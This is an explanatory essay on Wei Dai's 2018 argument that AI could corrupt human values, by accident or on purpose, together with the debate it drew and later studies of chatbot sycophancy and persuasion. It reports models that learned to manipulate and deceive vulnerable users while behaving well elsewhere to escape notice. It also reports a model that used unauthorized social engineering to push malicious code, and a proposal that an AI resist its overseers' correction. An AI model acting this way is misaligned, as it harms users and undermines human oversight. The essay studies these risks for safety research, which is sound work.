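# Wei Dai's "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety" and the choice of alignment research problems

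## What Wei Dai argued in 2018

"Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety" is a short essay that Wei Dai published on 16 December 2018 on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. According to Forethought's interview with him, *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai is a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and digital currency, and for long-standing contributions to AI safety, decision theory and metaphilosophy (the study of what philosophical reasoning is). Much safety research in 2018 was about how to build an AI that tries to do what its user wants. Dai argued that such an AI could accidentally damage its user's values, and that other people's AIs would have strong reasons to damage them deliberately.

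The argument uses four ideas from AI research. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, called an AI aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He later called this intent alignment, for example in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research. The definition concerns only motives, so an assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges still counts as aligned if the assistant believes the person likes apples. Christiano accepted that an aligned AI could also make "moral or psychological errors", and Dai's first problem is of this kind.

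Corrigibility is the property of an AI that lets its operators correct, change or stop it. An adversarial example is an input, chosen deliberately or found by search, that makes a learned system give a badly wrong answer. The usual example, also used in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, is an image classifier that fails on pictures that would not fool a person. Distributional shift is a difference between the situations a system learned from and those it now faces. Issawiki's *Human safety problem*, a page of notes on Dai's idea, gives the example of a cleaning robot that learned its job in a factory and behaves dangerously in an office.

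Dai started from the idea that people are learned systems too, "designed" with little foresight, so they probably have the same kind of weaknesses, which he called human safety problems. For example, a person undergoes a distributional shift when they face a situation that nothing in their experience prepared them for. In the discussion under the essay, Dai wrote that he had come to believe humans "probably only behave sensibly in a small, hard to define region" of possible inputs, with bad behaviour all around it. This is worse than the more easily accepted view that people have something like software bugs and go wrong in rare cases.

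He had already raised a version of this with DeepMind. When *New safety research agenda* (Vika 2018) announced the lab's plan for training agents on feedback from their users, Dai asked what the team thought about the user not being safe. Jan Leike, who led the work, replied that the problem was obviously important but outside the scope of a paper about aligning one agent with one user. Dai doubted that the two problems could be separated so neatly, and offered an analogy. Suppose the user is itself an AI that has learned a partial utility function, a rule that scores outcomes correctly in a narrow range of cases and elsewhere returns a mixture of "I don't know" and random guesses. A second agent tries to help by searching for the outcome with the highest score, and ends up outside the range where the rule works. That agent is aligned with its user by a naive definition. Dai expected many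 people to find this unacceptable, and concluded that "aligning an agent with a user" is hard even to define without some account of how users go wrong.

### Corruption by accident

A workable definition of value corruption is a change in a person's values, caused by outside influence or a new situation, that the person would not endorse on careful reflection. Neither of Dai's 2018 essays defines the term formally, but "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety" names several ways an aligned AI might cause such a change.

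AI could give people so much power, or put them in such novel situations, that their moral development cannot keep up. In an earlier draft, Dai described this as an AI-assisted version of the old problem that power corrupts, but he also had in mind a less familiar problem, in which people's values no longer give them answers. His best illustration came in a discussion a few days before the essay. Someone playing a game on a very powerful computer finds that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. May the player shut the game down? Does it help to save the state first, if the player never intends to resume? What if a single seed number would recreate the same creatures, or if identical copies are already running elsewhere in the galaxy? People's intuitions formed in a world without such cases, so Dai saw little reason to trust them here. Leaving the game running just in case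 isn't safe either, because if shutting it down would have been fine, the player wastes resources that could have done some good.

AIs could also invent options that parts of the human motivational system cannot resist. Dai mentioned more powerful versions of video game and social media addiction. This could happen without anyone intending harm. For example, a company that asks its AI for a more enjoyable game may get one that people cannot stop playing.

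Dai also wrote that AIs trying to find out what people want could "in effect be searching for adversarial examples on our value functions". An AI that tries many possibilities and keeps the one its user rates most highly is doing roughly what a researcher does when searching for an image that fools a classifier. Dai thought milder cases already existed, and suggested that many ineffective charities act as adversarial examples for the part of the brain that judges how much good a person is doing.

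Finally, an AI could produce moral or philosophical arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, either because the user asked for arguments or in a sincere attempt to help.

Neither essay contains any calculation, so the following toy example is this reference's own. An AI drafts 1,000 moral arguments and shows its user the most persuasive one. Each argument's persuasiveness is its soundness plus an error, and the error stands for everything that makes an argument convincing without making it right. Soundness and error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Persuasiveness then has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 3.2414 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning argument scores about

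3.2414 × √2 ≈ 4.6.

On average, soundness contributes to the winner's score in proportion to its share of the variance:

1² / (1² + 1²) = 1/2.

About 2.3 of the 4.6 is therefore soundness. The user gets a good argument and thinks it twice as good as it is.

Now suppose that people judge the topic badly, so the error's standard deviation rises to 3. Persuasiveness then has a standard deviation of √10, and the winner scores about 10.3. Soundness's share of that score falls to 1/(1 + 9), or one tenth, which is about 1.0. The winning argument is more than twice as persuasive as before and less than half as sound. About one time in seven, it is less sound than the average draft. Searching a million drafts instead of a thousand mostly adds error. The winner's soundness rises from about 1.0 to 1.5, while its error rises from about 9.2 to 13.8.

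The model assumes that the AI selects on persuasiveness alone, that the drafts are independent, and that nobody checks the winner. It also assumes normal distributions, which is fairly optimistic, because the winning argument is then still sounder, on average, than one picked at random. If extreme errors were much more common than a normal distribution allows, the winner's soundness would fall back towards the average as the AI searched through more drafts. A user who took time over the argument and discussed it with friends would in effect reduce the error. The values 1 and 3 are arbitrary, so the example is not evidence of how badly people judge real moral arguments. It does show that an AI can mislead its user without intending to, by searching hard for what the user finds convincing.

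Dai argued that even an AI that cares about its user may have no safe way to be careful. It will face choices that it cannot settle without knowing more about the user's values, and it may not know how to ask without influencing the answer. A very cautious AI either does nothing or accepts a long run of poor but safe-looking decisions, while a less cautious one may corrupt the user despite trying hard not to.

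Dai expected new addictions and disruptive technologies to arrive even without AI. But he argued that AI would by default make matters much worse, because it would speed up their invention more than the understanding of how to handle them.

### Corruption on purpose

The second problem arises in a world with many AIs, some unaligned and others aligned with different owners. Each owner has an incentive to use AI to shift other people's values in ways that benefit the owner, and Dai noted that this holds even when everyone else loses more than the owner gains. Intent alignment does not remove this incentive, because an AI that manipulates strangers on its owner's behalf may be doing what its owner wants.

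Dai thought that attackers would have the easier job. Manipulating a person is an ordinary optimization problem, and machine learning does well on it because success is easy to measure: the target either has or hasn't accepted the new values or started to act in the attacker's favour. To train a defender, someone would have to label many messages as either manipulation or honest, useful discussion, and nobody has a reliable rule for telling them apart. An argument that changes a person's mind about animals, for example, could be either. The defender could instead cut off all outside contact, including contact with other humans, since they might be passing on what an AI had told them to say. Dai considered this a bad trade-off because people need conversation with others to develop morally at all.

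That drawback is greater for some users than for others, which leads to Dai's other asymmetry. Some AIs have simple goals, either because they are unaligned or because their users believe their own values are simple. Others serve users who have complicated values, are quite unsure which moral views are right, and want room to change their minds. Dai expected AIs with simple goals to have a substantial advantage both in changing other people's values and in protecting their own. In the discussion he imagined people who just want to maximize the complexity of the universe, or the glory of their god. They see no need for further moral development, so they can tell their AI to block any message that might change their values. Someone who is morally uncertain cannot do the same without also blocking arguments that might correct a mistake.

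Wei Dai acknowledged that people who aren't fanatics could also be tempted to corrupt others' values. He wrote that he would not want to do this to people who shared roughly his own outlook, but that he might be willing to manipulate someone whose values were very likely wrong, especially if that person was trying to do the same to him. Good intentions are therefore a weak protection against value corruption, since even someone worried about it can see himself taking part.

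Dai hedged his claims about both asymmetries, writing that the advantage of attack was "apparent" and that simple goals "seem" to win, and he supported them with reasoning alone. The claim about simple values is the weaker of the two because it depends both on the attackers' advantage and on certainty having few drawbacks. A person who blocks every unwelcome message will miss some useful facts along with the manipulation. Other researchers raised objections to both problems at once.

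### The companion essay

Three days earlier, on 13 December, Dai had published "Three AI Safety Related Ideas". He had condensed three planned posts into one because a health problem made it hard for him to type. The two problems had helped motivate a proposal in that essay.

"Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety" opens with the idea that AI design is both an opportunity and a duty to address human safety problems. Dai argued that researchers should ask whether a given design makes human weaknesses worse than another design would. They should not start by assuming that humans are safe and then try to show that a team of humans stays safe as it adds more and more powerful AIs. Design is an opportunity because AIs are new. Society could shift power from humans, who are probably unsafe, to AIs that engineers had built to be safe from the ground up. Or AIs could support the safety mechanisms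 people already have, which for Dai included moral and philosophical reflection.

The proposal is a hybrid approach built on idealized humans. Dai's example of an idealized human is a whole-brain emulation (a detailed computer simulation of a particular person's brain) living with others in a familiar and supportive virtual environment, where nobody outside can manipulate them. Dai explained in the discussion that idealized humans could still have strange experiences, but only when they felt ready. An AI could then take as its final goal whatever a group of these people would conclude after full reflection.

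Running the simulation would take far too much computing power, at least at first. Dai, who thanked Vladimir Nesov for the idea, suggested giving the AI a hint that, for now, it can best serve its final goal by learning from actual humans. Learning from them is only a means to that goal. If they become corrupted, the AI may still grow powerful enough to stop relying on them and work out directly what the idealized humans would want.

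For this protection to work, Dai argued, the AI should not wait for real people to start contradicting one another before it looks beyond their views, because they might all be corrupted in the same direction. It should also resist any attempt by real people to change its final goal, which means it is not corrigible, at least not by the people living alongside it. Dai saw a general conflict between corrigibility and safety, and wrote that "in some ways corrigibility is actually opposed to safety". Whether the hybrid approach is an improvement therefore depends on which is more likely, a mistake by the designers when they set the final goal or the corruption of the people who would otherwise correct it.

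The remaining idea concerns which kinds of thinking AI speeds up. Dai put it in terms of the polynomial hierarchy, a ranking of computational problems by how many layers of "there is" and "for every" they contain. Near the bottom are problems of the form "is there an *x* that passes this test?", where the test is quick to run. One level up are problems of the form

∃*x* ∀*y* φ(*x*, *y*),

which asks whether there is an *x* such that the test φ comes out true for every *y*. Leike had given a concrete reading of this formula in the discussion of DeepMind's agenda, as Vika's page records: one AI proposes a plan *x*, another looks for its worst weakness *y*, and a human judges whether the plan survives. Dai's worry was that several approaches to alignment would mainly speed up work that resembles the lower levels, where answers are comparatively easy to check. Philosophical progress might resemble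 problems much higher up, or outside the hierarchy altogether, or people might not know how to pose it as a problem of this sort at all.

When a reader asked how an aligned AI could do harm in this way, Dai described a world without nuclear weapons in which someone builds an aligned AI that is extremely good at designing them but only slightly better than humans at everything else. Several nations have access to it, and each AI is faithful to its user. Everyone would prefer that nobody developed the bomb, yet the weapons arrive sooner relative to everything else. The same problem arises when technology outpaces philosophy. In the later essay, this imbalance also causes accidental corruption, because people gain new powers before they have worked out what to do with them.

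### Where the argument came from

In January 2019 Dai explained how these writings fit into a longer line of thought. He had argued for years that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. At first he saw only a few ways to do this. People could solve the important questions in advance and program the answers into AIs, they could understand philosophical reasoning well enough to program that in instead, or AIs could learn it from humans or simulations of humans.

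Others then suggested two more possibilities, which made him slightly more optimistic. Humanity might agree to halt technological progress some time after AI arrives and spend thousands or millions of years thinking. Alternatively, AIs might be corrigible to their users. Some users would care about getting philosophy right, and their AIs would protect them and get them a fair share of resources until the philosophical questions were settled. Dai said that his writings on human safety problems were partly a response to this hope for corrigible AIs, and were meant to show how hard it would be to keep those users safe in the meantime. According to an exchange under *The argument from philosophical difficulty*, relying on corrigible AIs requires both users who care about philosophy and solutions to intentional and unintentional value corruption.

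Dai took corruption so seriously because he thought people still had most of their moral thinking ahead of them, so their ability to keep doing it well needed protecting. If their present values were already the right ones, an AI could in principle record them early and protect the record instead.

Dai did not consider the underlying concern new, though he complained that researchers had mostly responded with silence when he raised it. He credited coherent extrapolated volition as a precursor. This was Eliezer Yudkowsky's early proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown closer to the people they wished to be, to the extent that their wishes then agreed. Dai said the proposal clearly took human safety problems into account, since it does not treat people's current wishes as final. His idealized humans serve a similar purpose, with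 more emphasis on the environment in which they think.

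## Whether the two dangers are real

In a comment on his essay, Dai asked why he seemed to be the first person to publicize such an obvious parallel between human minds and machine learning systems. Several researchers replied that they accepted the basic point, but they disagreed with him about how much it added, how well people's reasoning protects them, and whether it makes sense to call someone's values mistaken.

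### The objections of 2018

Paul Christiano thought few people would dispute that some inputs make people behave badly by their own ideals, and he asked what else the comparison with security flaws in machine learning added. Both the details of the problem and the possible remedies looked quite different to him in the two cases. Dai answered that the comparison had led him to his "small region" view, so he now trusted human judgment much less and thought the problem harder to solve.

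That answers Christiano's question but gives little reason to share the view. The closest thing to a direct comparison is a set of vision experiments that Google DeepMind (2024) reported. Researchers altered pictures slightly so that a classifier would mislabel them, then showed people pairs of pictures and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Participants chose the picture altered towards that answer more than half the time, but they still clearly saw the original object, which the classifier no longer identified. People therefore share the weakness in a much milder form, at least in vision, though their moral judgment could be more or less vulnerable.

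The size of the region may also matter less than Dai suggested. It could be tiny compared with all possible situations and still include nearly everything a person meets in a lifetime, so the danger depends on how often AI takes people outside it. Christiano's concession that deliberating correctly is much harder than manipulating values helps Dai's case more than the analogy does.

Rohin Shah, a researcher who wrote a weekly newsletter on alignment, thought the analogy was weaker than it looked. He expected people's quick moral intuitions to go badly wrong in unfamiliar environments, but people can also reason explicitly and often know the limits of their knowledge, which should help them notice when intuition is failing. Dai granted that explicit reasoning might reach the right answers eventually, given enough time and friendly company, though perhaps only for the few people who are especially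 good at it. In the meantime, an argument can be extremely persuasive and wrong. Intuition and reasoning can check each other, but both can err in the same direction, as when someone wants a conclusion to be true, or a person can be so confident in one that they override the other. Dai thought this protection often worked against human manipulators but would probably fail against anything that optimized harder. He suggested Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases where it had failed against humans alone.

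Shah agreed on balance, but noted that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike those in which humans evolved, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures very close to their training data. Dai wondered whether anyone had tried having different kinds of AI system check one another. Shah replied that images that fool one deep learning model tend to fool others, so combining several mostly doesn't help. Methods that work differently, such as comparing a picture with the most similar known ones, seemed more robust. By the same logic, reasoning protects a person from the errors of intuition only to the extent that its own errors are different.

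People also have to use explicit reasoning for it to protect them. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was human and others that it was an AI. In fact, a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's starting view. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine. People might argue harder about something that matters more to them than exercise, but the result counts against treating explicit reasoning as an automatic defence.

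Another commenter doubted that values could have adversarial examples. A classifier is wrong when it calls a cat a chair, but the commenter saw no standard outside a person's values by which those values could be wrong. The commenter expected to be indifferent between two completely alien situations, and thought that any argument that created a preference would probably do so by changing beliefs about facts.

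Dai had no formal answer, but he argued that some values are more arbitrary than others. A value learned in childhood, or backed by a deep philosophical justification, seems less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain. A value that results from random extrapolation to unfamiliar situations seems closer to the one caused by the cosmic ray. He suggested that philosophical reasoning might show whether there is a right way to extend the less arbitrary values. He also conceded that people may be unable to judge a sufficiently alien situation at all, because their values apply to their mental models of the world.

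The objection refutes the idea that values can be false in the way a photograph's label can. It is weaker against the idea of value corruption, because the standard there is the person's own careful reflection. Someone who can't stop playing a game and wishes they could is a clear example, and it doesn't require objective morality. In harder cases, careful reflection could lead to several different conclusions, depending on which arguments the person hears first. The commenter's objection is well founded in these cases, because no single conclusion can serve as the standard.

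A further comment posed a dilemma. If nobody can ever identify the situations in which human values misbehave, the problem is hopeless. If people can identify them, as they do with social media addiction, then their complete values never really misbehave, and neither will those of an AI that models people accurately. But people may identify a problem too late to prevent harm. A gambler may recognize an addiction only after losing a house, though friends may see it years earlier. A well-designed AI could help with the errors that people can eventually recognize, but it has to act on its knowledge of them. Dai had pointed out elsewhere in the discussion that, under some alignment schemes, an AI would care about value corruption only as much as its user does.

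Shah's other objection concerned deliberate corruption. He saw it as one case of a more general danger: competing superintelligent AIs could do bad things even if each were aligned with its owner, much as nuclear powers might. He didn't see why values deserved special attention, and preferred to avoid such a competition altogether, though he admitted that this seemed very hard. Dai replied that AIs might solve the general problem if they were very good at cooperating, for example by merging in a way that each side could verify. But he argued that the terms of a merger would reflect the balance of power beforehand. If people with simple values had the advantage in manipulation, the merged AI would serve them better than it served people who were morally uncertain. Shah later called this plausible, but wasn't confident either way.

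This is Dai's most successful reply, because it explains how corruption could do lasting harm even if the AIs never fight. Another reason to treat values separately is that people whose values have changed may welcome the result, while a country that loses a war knows it has lost. The reply still depends on the untested claim that simple values have an advantage. It also assumes that much of the manipulation happens before the AIs strike their bargain, but owners who saw the contest coming would have a reason to settle early.

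### Evidence on accidental corruption

In 2018 both sides had to rely on analogies and history. Researchers can now test parts of the dispute on chatbots, and one chatbot became an unplanned test case in spring 2025.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its ChatGPT models. The new version flattered users and validated their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The update had done well in OpenAI's usual tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off,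 but the company released it anyway.

OpenAI unintentionally trained a model to flatter users by rewarding responses they rated highly, even though they would not have asked for flattery. Similarly, an AI that picks the most persuasive of 1,000 arguments selects mostly for persuasiveness. But people noticed the flattery within days, as Shah might have predicted. Because the flattery was crude, the episode is weak evidence about subtler influence.

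Marcus Williams and colleagues deliberately produced a subtler version in a 2024 paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive the users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved well towards everyone else, which would make the problem hard to spot in a random sample of conversations. Extra safety training helped in some settings but made the manipulation less obvious in others. The experiment shows that ordinary training can teach models to find users' weaknesses where they exist. It can't show how many real people have such weaknesses, because the researchers designed the ones in the simulated users.

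In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Sycophantic answers left people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet participants rated these answers as better and trusted the model more. This is close to what Dai described, since the AI shifted a moral judgment and its users approved. But the judgment concerned a single quarrel, and a person can misjudge a quarrel without their values changing.

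The best evidence about ordinary use comes from *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues. The team used AI to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that Claude might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations and were more common when people talked about relationships and other personal matters. Claude sometimes confirmed stories of persecution, passed firm moral judgment on someone the user had described, or wrote entire personal messages that users appeared to send word for word. Some of those users later said they regretted sending them. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm.

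Even a rate below one in a thousand affects many people when a chatbot has millions of users. The regrets matter more for Dai's argument than the rate, because they are a rough sign that people did not endorse the influence when they looked back. Researchers can't tell from a transcript whether a user's values changed for the worse without the user ever regretting it.

### Evidence on deliberate influence

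Persuasion is easier to study, since researchers can tell an AI to change someone's mind and check whether it does. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest contest between AI and skilled humans, comprising four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The human persuaders included debating champions who had chosen the topics, prepared for hours, and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000.

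| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI won mainly by volume, writing 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted persuasion, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People could hardly tell the difference, since the share of false claims correlated only 0.05 with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up. This counts against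 Shah's hope that explicit reasoning will catch bad arguments, at least during a fast conversation of about 14 minutes.

When participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a conversation with the AI also raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, a 2026 study of attitudes and behaviour, also found sizable effects on what people did. Yet Hackenburg and colleagues note, based on earlier work, that effects on attitudes and on actions can be unrelated, so a large shift in opinion does not reliably predict behaviour.

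Most of the influence also wore off. In September 2026 the team asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A single conversation thus had a small lasting effect on policy opinions, and these experiments give no evidence that it changed anyone's deeper values.

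Repeated influence might do more. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in daily life in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 points. If this larger effect faded as much as the AI's effect did in Hackenburg's experiments, about 3 of the 21 points would be left after some months.

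Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. This is good evidence against one simple route to mass manipulation, since a chatbot that has to wait for someone to mention an economic policy gets few chances to persuade. It is weaker evidence about Dai's scenario, in which an AI could choose its own topics and methods and look for whatever works on a particular person.

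Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues from the gap between experiments and ordinary life. If campaigns and intelligence agencies already had superhuman persuaders, he says, their effects should be visible, and he finds no evidence of them. Successful covert influence would be hard to see, so the lack of evidence isn't conclusive, but it should lower estimates of how much harm current systems do. AI systems do sometimes attempt manipulation. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that, while trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge in summer 2026, used social engineering without authorization to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The model sought to influence one decision and didn't need to change the maintainer's values, and the same will be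 true of much manipulation by AIs.

### Tests of defences

Some simple defences work without a rule for telling manipulation from useful discussion, though Dai thought a defender would need one. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some participants a short warning before they talked to a persuasive AI, telling them that people can prompt language models to persuade and that a model may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings cut the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the AI would take added no significant protection. The warnings did not significantly reduce general trust in AI.

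*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, another experiment from 2026, also found that disclosure reduces persuasion. Its participants saw a card that revealed the chatbot's persuasive purpose and its exact instructions. The researchers made the test harder by choosing mostly policy proposals on which AI had been especially persuasive before. The model's own refusals were a less dependable safeguard, since it refused to argue for a flat tax in only 5 of 10 trial runs.

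These results weaken Dai's claim that attackers have the advantage, since a few sentences of text undid about half of an AI's effect. Limiting how fast and how much an AI can write would probably help too. But none of these measures is specific to bad arguments. A warning that makes people resist a misleading case for a policy may also make them resist a sound one. Dai's morally uncertain user needs a defence that makes people more discerning without making them more sceptical of everything, and Orchinik and Rand leave open how to achieve that. A dishonest attacker also won't provide a warning, so someone else has to.

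### From opinions to values

The experiments measured agreement with policies, donations, confidence in a quarrel and ratings of a chatbot, whereas Dai feared lasting changes in values. Someone can change their mind about housing policy because of a new fact while their values stay the same. A person whose values have shifted may also give the same answers to a survey about housing as before.

A direct test of accidental corruption would need to randomly assign people to an AI trained for their approval or to one trained differently, and follow both groups for months or years. Researchers would have to measure the trade-offs participants were willing to make, such as how much money or comfort they would give up for a stranger, and compare any changes with those that happen anyway as people age and learn. They would also need a substitute for careful reflection. They could tell participants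 how the AI had influenced them, give them the best opposing arguments and time to talk with people outside the experiment, and see which changes they kept. A change that someone kept might be moral progress or corruption that had also affected their reflection.

To test deliberate corruption, researchers could set one AI to change a person's values and another to protect them, and mix the attacker's messages with honest ones that the person would be glad to have read. The defender would lose points for letting manipulation through and for blocking honest messages. Comparing people who are certain of their values with people who are not would test Dai's claim that certainty is an advantage. Because corrupting someone's values would do the harm the experiment was meant to study, researchers would have to limit themselves to minor or easily reversed changes, which may be a poor guide to the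 ones Dai worried about.

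## Whether alignment researchers should work on these problems now

Most of the researchers who answered Dai in 2018 accepted that AI might corrupt human values, but they disagreed about who should work on the problem and when. Such choices usually depend on a problem's importance, its tractability (how much progress extra work would bring) and its neglectedness (how little work it receives relative to its importance).

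### The positions of 2018 and 2019

Dai found the silence about human safety problems puzzling and offered several possible explanations. Researchers might be too absorbed in narrow technical questions, worried about public relations, or so optimistic about AI safety that they didn't want evidence that it was harder than they thought. Badly designed institutions might also be steering them away from the topic. When Rohin Shah suggested leaving the problem for later, Dai said that this made sense, but that researchers should at least acknowledge that the problem existed and that someone would have to solve it. If a safety plan depends on users being safe but doesn't state that assumption, it looks complete, and researchers are unlikely to look for what is missing.

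Shah had a less troubling explanation for the silence. He said that writing for the public takes time that people spend on their own research instead, and that those who agree with a post usually say nothing. He guessed that most researchers would agree in private that the problem was worth thinking about. He may well be right, but newcomers and funders won't learn that there is work to do if researchers agree silently.

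Paul Christiano said his disagreement with Dai was mild and quantitative, about importance multiplied by marginal tractability. He supported work on human safety problems, but thought it was fairly clear that he himself should keep working on intent alignment. Dai worried that if this reasoning applied to people like Christiano, it might rule out almost everyone qualified. Christiano replied that he was one of the main people developing what he considered the most plausible approach to intent alignment, and had built up intuitions about it that were hard to pass on. This is a good reason for Christiano to continue that work, but it doesn't apply to a researcher who hasn't yet specialized.

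In Christiano's approach, people and AI assistants train a more capable AI, then repeat the process with the new one. He distinguished the people who train the AI from those who later use it. The trainers' weaknesses are part of the intent alignment problem, and any solution has to tolerate them because most will never go away. Shah had hoped to address human safety problems by training the supervisors well. Christiano pointed out that this can't work for users, because a trained supervisor can't replace the person whose wishes the AI is meant to serve. Alignment researchers were therefore already working on part of what worried Dai, but the two problems in his essay mostly concern users.

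Christiano suggested several kinds of work that could help users. Researchers could study how to deliberate well and what corrupts people's values. They could try to make AIs better at helping people clarify what they want, so that this skill keeps pace with skill at manipulation. Institutions and policies could reduce the pressure on people's values. Default settings matter because many users have no firm view about how their preferences should change, so the designers of a potentially manipulative product choose for them. Finally, very wise people could gain more influence, for example by acquiring resources or earning others' trust.

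Christiano expected AIs eventually to do far more of this work than humans, but he admitted that "a lot of damage could be done" before they were good enough to make today's thinking obsolete. This weakens the case for waiting, because a later AI may understand deliberation much better than anyone does now but can't change the defaults that people lived with in the meantime.

Shah made the best case for waiting. Some researchers hope to improve safety step by step as AI becomes more capable, which seemed to him much more tractable than solving the whole problem at once. These researchers can leave human safety problems for later. He made an exception for people aiming at the full problem, including Dai and Christiano, and said that they did think about human safety problems. He also found it harder to publish papers on the topic.

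Later events partly support Shah. The experiments on chatbots that flatter or persuade people would have been impossible in 2018, because the chatbots didn't exist. Someone who spent the intervening years on other alignment work could now study accidental corruption with much better tools. But waiting helps only if somebody eventually works on the problem, and it may remain hard to publish on.

In January 2019 Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, listed "the human safety problem" as one of six arguments for taking AI safety seriously. He argued that no human is safe enough to hold absolute power over the long term. He thought that if a computer ran his brain for a billion years, his values would very likely shift in ways his original self would reject. Committees and democracies didn't seem much safer to him over such periods. He thought AI would make the problem worse but might also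 help limit the drift, and that people could perhaps postpone the problem until civilization was stable. He later added a note that he no longer really thought of it as an AI safety problem.

Ngo's view makes sense for the problem he described, since values could drift over a billion years without any AI. It is less convincing for Dai's, because although a civilization can wait until it is stable to worry about the distant future, AIs could begin manipulating people long before then and affect what kind of stability results.

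### The argument from legibility

In 2018 Dai mainly argued that the two problems were real and neglected. His *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, posted on 4 November 2025, gives a more general reason to choose such problems over better-known ones.

Dai called a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to deploy an AI, or let others deploy one, while the problem appears unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may well deploy the AI or allow its deployment anyway. He noted that legibility is a spectrum.

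If researchers solve a legible problem, leaders have one less reason to wait, so powerful AI arrives sooner and there is less time to solve the illegible problems. Dai concluded that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value for preventing an existential catastrophe, much like work that makes AI more capable. Work on illegible problems doesn't speed up the arrival of powerful AI in this way.

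He also argued that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then hold off on deploying AI until someone solves it. He ranked this above trying to solve illegible problems directly, because researchers are unlikely to solve a problem while it is obscure, and a company is unlikely to adopt the solution to a problem it doesn't recognize. Once a problem becomes legible, further work on it may do harm if other illegible problems remain, so Dai advised organizations to be ready to change direction.

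The idea came to Dai when he was trying to work out why he felt bad that Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. Dai had often said he wanted more philosophers in the field, but he realized he really wanted them to work on illegible problems, at first by making those problems more legible. When a commenter pointed out that Carlsmith could make them more legible to Anthropic's employees, Dai agreed and hoped he would.

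Dai's examples of legible problems included an AI that helps terrorists build biological weapons on request. He initially gave no illegible ones, because he expected most readers to misunderstand them or deny that they were real problems. So many people asked that five days later he published a list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, which has four groups:

- Philosophical problems, including probability, decision theory, metaethics and metaphilosophy, and the possibility of influencing universes much larger than ours.
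- Problems with particular ideas, such as utilitarianism, corrigibility, "provable" safety, coherent extrapolated volition and Christiano's approach to alignment.
- Human-AI safety, which covers conflicts between people's values, the desire for status, and moralities that grow out of status games. It also covers distributional shifts that make people unsafe, either because AI gives them power or because AIs manipulate them, intentionally or not.
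- Strategy, including the difficulty of winning an AI race while being careful, the concentration of power after advanced AI arrives, the likely advantage of attack over defence, and the need for AIs that are good at philosophy. The last entry is the problem of illegible problems itself.

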